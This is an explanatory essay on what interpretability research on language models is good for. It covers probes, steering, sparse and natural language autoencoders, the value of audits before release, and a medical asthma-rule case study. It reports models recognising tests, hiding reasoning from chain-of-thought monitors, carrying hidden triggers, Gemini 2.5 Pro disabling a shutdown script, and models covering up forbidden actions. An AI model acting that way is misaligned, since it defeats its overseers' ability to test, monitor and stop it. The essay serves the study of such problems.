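# What understanding an AI model is good for besides fixing it

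## What it means to use an explanation of a model

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, often by examining the computation inside it. The field exists because engineers do not write the rules that a neural network follows. They choose a training procedure and data, and training then sets billions of numerical weights. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

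An engineer can use an explanation of a fault in several ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model (LLM) from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) traced this to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. An engineer who knows this can edit the model's internals to suppress the switch, or retrain the model on corrected data. The engineer can also delay its release, keep it out of products where a reply in the wrong language would do harm, or set up a filter to detect the switch. Only the edit is direct repair, in the sense that the engineer changes the mechanism the explanation describes. Retraining comes close, but the engineer uses the explanation to choose the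 data, and the training procedure then changes the model. The other options leave the model unchanged and affect only what people do with it.

Repairing a model also requires a stronger explanation than other uses do. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it contributes to a behaviour, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably, partly because other parts of the network can take over the mechanism's role. An explanation too weak to support a safe edit may still be strong enough to justify postponing a release.

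### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input. The list for one token at one layer is a vector, h. A single artificial neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to people, so reading the entries of h one at a time rarely helps. Researchers therefore look for weighted combinations of all the entries, called directions, that correlate with a property of interest.

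A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from h. The common linear form is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a learned list of weights as long as h, b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and fit w and b until p comes out high for one label and low for the other. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, built one probe for spam in emails and another for dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Their honesty examples came from a benchmark that asks a neutral question, such as the year in which workers completed the Eiffel Tower, and then asks again with pressure to give a false date. They kept only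 questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so that the probe would learn dishonesty and not ignorance.

The main weakness of probes is that they can learn superficial features of their training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe reached 0.87 and 0.71 on two versions of an insider-trading scenario, but only 0.61 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Probes trained on the new scenarios scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations held the information, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that did not generalize.

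Researchers can also find a direction without fitting a classifier, by subtracting one average from another:

v = mean(h | refused prompts) − mean(h | answered prompts)

Here the two sets are prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers, and v is the model's refusal direction. The product v·h measures how strongly a new activation points towards refusal. Because v is an average, it can hide variation among the individual differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with such directions works best when those differences all point roughly the same way. When they vary more, steering has smaller effects and more inputs shift opposite to the intended direction.

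Steering puts a direction to work on the model itself. While the model runs, researchers replace h with

h' = h − αv

where α sets the strength. Subtracting the refusal direction makes a model more likely to comply, and adding it makes refusal more likely. Nobody has to retrain anything, which is much of the appeal. But the effects vary a good deal across prompts, concepts and models, and steering can cost task accuracy and output quality, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) notes from earlier work.

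Researchers using probes and mean differences must know in advance what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to remove that requirement. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation as h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are a large dictionary of directions and z lists the amount of each direction, with nearly all amounts zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of z, which pushes the SAE to use few directions at a time. Each direction is a feature, which people or other models label based on the inputs that activate it most. For instance, when Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a sum whose answer was 491, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found active features that responded to numbers ending in 91.

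Researchers disagree about whether the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) match anything the model computes with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. On real activations, they fixed parts of the SAEs at random values, and these SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The fact that a feature is easy to label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

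A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences instead of features. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained recovered 60 to 80% of the variance. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The text for the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then used "rabbit" as the rhyme.

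This training requires the sentences to be useful for reconstruction but not to be true, and NLAs do invent things. The text for the couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. People can catch an invention like this by reading the prompt, but they can't check a sentence about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more accurate than specifics, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true, so they read for themes and confirm them by other methods. An NLA also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a companion piece for general readers.

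### Correlation and cause

An accurate probe shows that people can decode a property from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The property may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. For example, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, 37 times the rate of chance.

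Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what affects the model's answers. They applied a published truth probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight Google model, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they ranked features by how closely they lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing equally large sets flipped 6% when the features ranked high only for the probe, and 1% when the researchers picked them at random. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping certain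 middle-layer activations changed the count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

To get causal evidence, researchers change an activation and see what the model does next. Steering is one such test. Another removes the probe's own direction from the activation,

h' = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether the model gets worse at the task. If it does, something along that direction mattered. If it does not, little follows, since the network may carry the same information elsewhere. With the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the NLA's text so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "carrot" became "cheese", passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference. The attempt succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the commonest new endings. That is decent evidence that the text had picked out a real plan,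 and a fair measure of how loose the grip still is.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about how a model works using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, on which evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. If activations at some layer predict refusals, that is associational evidence that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If editing those activations changes the refusal rate, that is interventional evidence about the effect of that edit on the prompts tested. It does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will withstand new attacks. A counterfactual claim concerns a single past event, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which it gave harmful help.

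### Uses other than repair, and the evidence they need

Monitoring requires the least from an explanation. A company that runs a probe over conversations in a live product needs it to raise an alarm at the right times, and Barez and colleagues accept that correlation is enough for that. But the correlation has to hold on the inputs users send, which may differ from those used in training or testing. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and a probe's performance can be uneven under one, as the fall from 0.87 to 0.61 in the role-play experiment shows.

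Detecting deception also begins with a signal that flags suspicious replies. To show that the model is actually deceiving its users, researchers have to intervene on it. Nobody can observe a model's intentions directly, so researchers often practise on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw.

Some decisions depend on how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. A correlation can predict that behaviour if it still holds on those inputs, but past accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will. Knowing which internal process produces the behaviour, and that it will still operate in the new setting, gives a better reason for confidence. Choices about data and training methods also depend on causes. A developer who drops a group of examples to change a behaviour is assuming that those examples produced it. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example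 contributed to an output, can help identify such examples, and retraining without them tests the assumption.

Before releasing a model, developers test it and infer from the results how it will behave after release. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this inference whether or not the model states it. A probe or an NLA can suggest that a model has this awareness, but to learn whether it caused the good behaviour, researchers have to suppress it and run the test again. Barez and colleagues accordingly consider it improper to judge a model's safety from probe results, but they approve of using probes for early detection and for choosing what to examine next.

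People investigating an incident want to know why a model did a particular thing on a particular occasion. This is a counterfactual question, the hardest kind on Pearl's ladder, but if they kept the input and the model, they can often rerun the episode with one thing changed.

### When an explanation has made a difference

It is easier to list uses for an explanation of a model than to show that anyone did something differently because of it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability work as actionable if it yields insights about a model that inform actions aimed at some goal outside interpretability. It defines an action as a human decision "that would not have been taken otherwise".

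That last condition is strict. If a company inspects a model's activations, finds nothing alarming and releases the model on the planned date, it has acted on the inspection only if it would have delayed the release without that reassurance.

Orgad and colleagues grade work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely someone has specified the action, from a vague remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to a specification that an engineer could follow. Validation is how well anyone has tested the action, from an untried idea to systematic evidence of a benefit outside interpretability. Work can score high on one scale and low on the other. For example, proposals for checking scientific models by their internals can be quite concrete but untested. Model editing, where researchers rewrite a stored fact in the weights, scores high on both. It grew out of an earlier finding about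 how some layers store information, which scored low on both when it appeared. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that research can develop this way, and they do not ask every piece of research to be useful immediately.

They also object to "grading on a curve", the habit of comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A steering method should have to outperform a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning, and on one benchmark they cite, prompting and fine-tuning often did better. They make this comparison mainly for methods that alter a model's output, but it also applies to a release decision or an investigation, where the alternative is usually a black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Those outputs include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. White-box methods, which inspect weights or activations, generally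 require more access and expertise.

Putting the definition and the comparison together gives a decision test of three questions:

- What decision was open?
- What would people have decided without the finding?
- Would a cheaper method have shown the same thing?

Suppose a probe flags deceptive replies in a new model and the developer delays the release. The probe affected that decision if testers had found nothing wrong in the transcripts and the developer would otherwise have released the model on schedule. But however accurate the probe was, it made no difference if testers had already found the same lies in the transcripts and their report would have been enough to delay the release.

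These three questions apply to every case in the following sections, and many cases will leave one of them partly unanswered. The hardest to answer is usually what people would have decided without the finding, because a company releases a given model only once. In a controlled experiment, researchers can give the tool to one team but not another and compare the results. A case report has no second team, so readers have to judge from dates, stated plans and whatever other evidence was available at the time.

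## The arguments for looking inside a model, and the case against

Much of the dispute over interpretability is about the third question of the decision test, whether an easier method would have shown the same thing. Anyone who recommends the extra work of examining a model's internals has to explain what black-box methods would miss.

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects about twenty arguments that interpretability would help prevent a catastrophe from AI. Neel Nanda, who later led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the list in one to three hours and called the thoughts scattered. Most of the arguments have little to do with repair. Developers could check a finished model for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour its makers did not intend, and release it only if they were confident in it. They could check for deception alone,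 which Nanda considered much less demanding. They could stop a training run that was going wrong, or learn from today's models how later ones would behave. Companies might also come to treat inspecting a model's internals as ordinary due diligence before a release.

A small discussion group rated nineteen of the arguments. It put general help to alignment research first, auditing for deception second and auditing a finished model third, though members disagreed more about the last than about any other argument near the top. Predicting future systems came seventh and the due-diligence norm twelfth. Nanda warns that these were off-the-cuff opinions. He later stood by the general claim that interpretability can help in many ways, but thought some of the arguments were much more important than others.

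### What tests can miss

A test samples a model's behaviour, so it can miss rare failures. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the conversations it will have with users. A model that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass them all about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so the testers can't confidently rule out that failure rate. In a product with a million conversations a day, it would mean 3,000 failures a day. This is the favourable case, because it assumes the tests don't differ systematically from the conversations.

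Two models can also give the same answers on every test and still follow different rules. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Some popular datasets for this task contained accidental clues that let models learn to answer correctly from only one of the two sentences. Researchers could not tell from a high score whether a model had compared the sentences or picked up the clues. They eventually exposed the shortcut by experimenting with the inputs, which is a point in favour of simpler methods that don't look inside the model, but somebody had to suspect the shortcut first. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability could reveal such shortcuts without that prior suspicion, and could predict which inputs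 will cause failures before anyone has seen one.

But they argue that a claim about a model's internals can serve as an evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They illustrate the difficulty with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine "El doctor". The translation is valid because Spanish requires a gender, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the masculine because the sentence was about a doctor. Researchers might find a neuron that controls the choice and still not know whether it detects doctors or men. If all the doctors in the training data were men and all the men were doctors, both kinds of neuron would respond to the same training sentences. A neuron that detects doctors would be evidence of bias and one that detects men would be harmless, but researchers couldn't tell which they had until they tried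 sentences unlike the training data.

According to Lee and colleagues, many current explanations fail here. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours or has different effects on similar inputs, and sometimes several features seem to explain one behaviour equally well. They cite a refusal feature that researchers identified using chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

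Tests are even less reliable when a model can tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. More tests of the same kind would not fix this, because a deceptive model could pass every test it recognised. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) cites a case where recognition has already distorted results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on alignment tests partly because it could tell that they were tests.

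Nanda expects a model's internals to be more revealing than its outputs because training acts on the outputs. The model gets no feedback on its activations, so it could become very good at hiding deception in its words without practising hiding it in its activations. If he learned that sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he says, he would have no idea how to think a deceptive thought that their instruments would miss. Others in the discussion group were less sure, because someone who knew about the mind-reading might get into the habit of acting without deliberating, and so have nothing incriminating in mind at the moment of deception. They preferred to use interpretability tools during training, to steer a model away from deception before it became sophisticated. Nanda doubted that the tools would keep working, since training would favour whatever they failed to detect. If he is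 right, a developer has to choose between training against a tool and relying on it later as an independent check.

The other low-effort method is to read the model's chain of thought. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, expected models to keep reasoning mostly in English, which people can monitor much more easily than activations. Reviewing the post more than a year later, he still thought this was 70 to 90% likely to be right. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning can still be useful, but it can become harder to monitor from one model to the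 next, which is a risk for a developer who relies on it alone. It can also leave out what an auditor wants to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was in a test and did not write this down.

### What an audit is worth

These arguments show that looking inside a model might reveal something. How useful that would be depends on what the developer would otherwise do. A made-up example in arbitrary units illustrates this.

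Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. Releasing a sound model gains 20, releasing a flawed one loses 100, and holding the model back yields 0. Without an audit, release is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

so the developer releases. More generally, if q is the chance of a flaw given everything the developer knows, release is the better choice as long as 20(1 − q) − 100q is above zero, which means as long as q is below one in six, or 16.7%.

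Now add an audit that catches 70% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.045), or 61%, and the developer holds the model back. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 3.4% and the developer releases. The plan as a whole is worth

0.9 × 0.95 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 14.1

The audit has therefore added 6.1, and the developer should be willing to pay up to that much for it, counting any delay.

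A poorer audit catches 30% of flaws and raises false alarms on 20% of sound models. An alarm from this audit raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to only 14.3%, which is below the threshold, so release is still the better choice. A developer who acted on the alarms anyway would end up with 7.4, less than with no audit. The alarms carry some information, but the audit adds nothing because they cannot change the decision.

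The good audit also adds less if the developer already has a behavioural test. A test that catches 60% of flaws, with 5% false alarms, is worth 13.1 by itself. Replacing it with the good audit adds 1.0.

| Check before release | Flaws caught | False alarms | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.0 |
| Good audit | 70% | 5% | 14.1 |
| Poor audit | 30% | 20% | 8.0 |
| Behavioural test | 60% | 5% | 13.1 |
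| Behavioural test and good audit, with independent errors | 88% | about 10% | 15.0 |
| Behavioural test on a flawed model that usually recognises it | 10% | 5% | 8.1 |

A developer can also use both the test and the audit, and hold the model back if either raises an alarm. This is worth 15.0 if the two miss flaws independently of each other, and 16.2 if the audit catches every flaw the test misses. But if the audit catches the same flaws as the test and a few more, adding it gains only 1.0, the same as the replacement. So two audits with the same catch rate can differ a good deal in value, depending on whether they find what the tests miss.

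The argument about deception matters most here. If flawed models usually recognise the behavioural test, so that it catches 10% of them instead of 60%, the test is worth 8.1, hardly more than no test. The good audit is then worth 6.0 more than the test, provided that models can't evade it in the same way.

An audit can also be valuable because a clean result lets a developer release a sound model it would otherwise have held back. If the chance of a flaw rises to 20%, releasing without an audit is worth −4, so a cautious developer holds the model back and gets 0. With the good audit, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 7.3%, which is low enough to release, and the plan of releasing only after a clean result is worth 9.2.

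Nobody knows what share of real hidden flaws researchers catch. They can measure this share on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have known flaws, but they then have to hope that natural flaws are about as easy to find.

### Objections and replies

Segerie argued in 2023 that interpretability offers almost no gain over easier methods, and that whatever people want to do with it, they could probably do better without it. He thought it was a poor way to predict future systems and that using it to detect deception was out of reach. He also worried that findings would help companies build more capable models, and that researchers would overestimate their own understanding.

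He reassessed these claims in a later review. He was more than 90% confident that he had been right about future systems, which interpretability had still not reliably predicted. He was less sure that other methods do better in general, and put his confidence between 30 and 70%. He still believed it because he could not name an interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He thought "out of reach" had been a little too strong for deception, and proposed saying instead that auditing for deception is much simpler without interpretability. He was surprised by how well probes for models with a planted hidden trigger generalised, but wondered whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He thought he had been wrong to call the research too dangerous to publish. He had mostly not changed his mind about false confidence,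 and mentioned a policy memo that had dismissed safety advocates by claiming that interpretability was already solved.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied under the original post that Segerie was applying the wrong standard to new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before people knew what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical uses. This is a decent reason to fund the research, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide about a release next month. Segerie is right to demand a comparison with ordinary methods for that decision.

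Since his review, researchers have produced evidence on both sides. Google DeepMind's team writes that it cannot think of a method it would expect to beat steering at suppressing evaluation awareness, because realistic test data are so hard to make. On the other hand, the same team tells of a case in which it never needed the internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they stopped there. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The Google DeepMind researchers could not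 find out why without access to those models.)

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that people need to run a model to trust it, and do not need to understand it. Shen treats an AI system as a deterministic tool, which always gives the same output for the same input once any random seed is counted as part of the input. To trust the tool is to expect it to fulfil a contract, which consists of the inputs people will use it on, the tasks that measure its behaviour and a rule for what counts as success. Its trustworthiness is then a probability,

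P(S = 1 | B)

where S = 1 means that the model fulfils the contract and B is everything people know about its behaviour. Shen calls the items in B behaviour certificates. They include results on unfamiliar data and mathematical proofs about what a given design can do. Shen concludes that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse after getting a pacemaker, and gradually stop.

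The argument works for a pacemaker because its owner repeatedly observes it doing the job that matters in the conditions that matter. A model that can detect tests is still deterministic in Shen's sense, but its inputs in testing differ from its inputs in later use, so repeating the tests doesn't show how it will behave later. Shen acknowledges that contracts often cover inputs unlike the training data, and that interpretability can require less data, can produce more relevant evidence, and copes better when people can't say in advance exactly what they want from a model. Those circumstances are common for a general-purpose language model, so this is a large concession. Interpretability still has the drawbacks Shen warns about. Someone who relies on an explanation of a model must also ask whether to trust the explanation, and a weak model that people can understand may deserve less trust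 than a strong one that they can't.

Other objections concern what the field has achieved so far. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends interpretability against most of its critics but concedes that it "has not really come close" to making AI safer. Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford University, gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and worked out the causes by informal analysis. OpenAI then adjusted the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or contributed to the solution. Potts writes that he would have felt convinced if one had, but he had no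 such success story to point to.

He then asks what he would do if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. In the near term, he would rely on large, varied teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, a bet on the bottom row of the table above, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

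Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out soon afterwards, is the obvious candidate for the missing success story. Google DeepMind describes it as a case where alignment evaluations of a leading model broke and interpretability researchers fixed them. But the DeepMind team also says the project was not really interpretability, because the researchers mainly used the model's internals to control it and had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on. So the work is a better response to Potts's complaint about safety than to the question of what understanding is good for.

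Nanda himself has become one of the field's more prominent doubters. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* (2025), he said he did not expect researchers ever to understand models well enough to offer "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, summarized him as warning that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

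It is hardest to show that a model is *not* deceptive, because a search that finds nothing may have missed something. Segerie gives the example of a model with a hidden trigger. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only on text without the trigger, he expects no feature for deception to appear. Finding such a feature would not prove that the model is deceptive either, because a model needs some representation of lying to recognise other people's lies.

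Developers can still use evidence that falls short of a guarantee. In the worked example, a clean result from the good audit lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 3.4%, which is enough to justify release. But if releasing a flawed model lost 10,000 instead of 100, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 0.2%. The same audit could not lower it that far, so the developer would hold the model back whatever the result, and the audit would have no value. Nanda's doubts therefore matter little for an ordinary product defect but a great deal for the catastrophes that motivated his list in 2022.

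### How two laboratories changed course

In the year before Google DeepMind's post of 1 December 2025, its interpretability team had been moving away from the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that write long chains of thought and act in complicated environments. Experiments on a network's internals were also hard to interpret because other parts of the network compensated for the changes. Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study because they now schemed, gamed their rewards and recognised tests, or at least showed hints of doing so.

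The team's experience with SAEs had a lot to do with the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant in practice. The researchers learned more by trying to use SAEs on actual tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a probe built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. SAEs did help discover things that nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team decided that this did not justify the effort the field was putting into SAEs, so it cut back its own work on them.

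The team now asks researchers to begin with a "North Star", a goal that would bring safe advanced AI closer, and then choose a proxy task, an objective test of progress that they can run on today's models. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, a suitable proxy task is to train a model with a secret goal and see whether colleagues who do not know it can extract it. The team wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and to develop new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. It regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not want everyone to stop working on it. The team answers "Maybe?" to the objection that it is just giving up, and says that it has given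 up on full reverse-engineering but feels good about its actual goal of making advanced AI go well.

The team itself points out a risk of proxy tasks. A lie detector that reacts only when a model openly admits to lying could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this worry by separating the goal of understanding a model from the goal of improving some measured outcome. It argues that working with internals requires more resources than using black-box methods, and that if both compete on the measured outcome, the projects that survive will be those that improved that outcome, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), because its text can contain made-up content and nobody can trace which part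 of an activation produced which part of the text.

This criticism of NLAs is half right. They are poor evidence about mechanisms, as their inventors admit, but they have done better on the second scoreboard than the essay suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents equipped with NLAs beat the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The broader worry about which projects survive is plausible, but the essay gives no example of a promising line of research that was abandoned for this reason. Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when researchers have to extract a secret goal or predict what a particular change to a prompt will do. This works best when someone knows the right answer or can check the prediction, and nobody may be able to do either with a naturally deceptive model.

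Ngo objected to the new strategy for much the same reasons he had objected to Segerie. He argued in a comment on the post that asking every project how it will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI without "solving" alignment. Ngo accepted that it might, but only with luck he would rather not depend on. Members of the Google DeepMind team disagree about how much free exploration to allow. The team thinks that some of the field should do it, but that too many people currently prefer it because it is enjoyable.

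Anthropic's interpretability researchers were already working in a looser style. According to the Google DeepMind post, Jack Lindsey's team picks an interesting question about a new model and tries things until it understands what is happening, using objective tasks mostly as a check at the end. Google DeepMind considers this approach unusually successful, crediting partly good judgement and partly early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

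A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change of priorities at Anthropic. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components that people can interpret and describing how the components work together. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that it had become harder to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which makes methods that read activations more urgent. Another was the growing need to investigate real incidents in which models had attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

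Anthropic's team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training, and it hopes to learn to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. But its time horizon is much shorter than the one Google DeepMind's team set a year earlier. The DeepMind team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially valued results within two to five.

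## Medicine and image recognition: decisions changed and users misled

The best-known case of an explanation changing a decision about a model began in the mid-1990s, when researchers in the Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, and hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and send the others home.

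*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight of these models. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352, all from a database covering 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died.

### The asthma rule

One of the models was a set of if-then rules that a program had learned from the data. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives some ordinary examples, such as that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 was at high risk and a patient younger than 23 with enough oxygen in the blood was at low risk. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project's neural network, says in a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications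 Such As Health Care* (2017), that one night the program also learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

The researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Doctors who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that lowered their death rate.

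The trouble came from the data, which covered only people in hospital. The models estimated

P(death | findings, usual hospital care)

but a doctor who is thinking of sending someone home needs to know

P(death | findings, treatment at home)

Cooper and colleagues openly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This is plausible for a healthy 20-year-old but fails for asthmatics, whose chance of dying was low because of the care they received.

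The researchers used this discovery to reject a different model, a neural network that was their most accurate but that nobody could read. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The network had learned from the same patients, so the researchers were certain that it had picked up the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatics or removing asthma from its inputs, but they had no good way to find out what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care, and the network would have recommended sending them home. The researchers went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each finding. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and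 change it to zero or a positive number.

Pregnancy was a hypothetical example, but the data contained real patterns of this kind. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on the same patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. In his talk, Caruana adds heart disease to the list. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers in the 1990s had no warning of those patterns. Caruana believes the old network had learned these patterns too, though he infers this from a different model.

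### What the safer choice cost

Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, so choosing logistic regression would mean giving up a lot of accuracy.

The real loss of accuracy was probably smaller, which would have made it much easier to turn down the unreadable network. The two figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a separate group of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Logistic regression did oddly badly there. Its score fell from 0.829 with 800 training patients to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. The rule learner scored 0.851 with only 35 rules, which was not significantly different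 statistically from the network's 0.863. On the larger dataset of hospital patients, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. In the 1997 report, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

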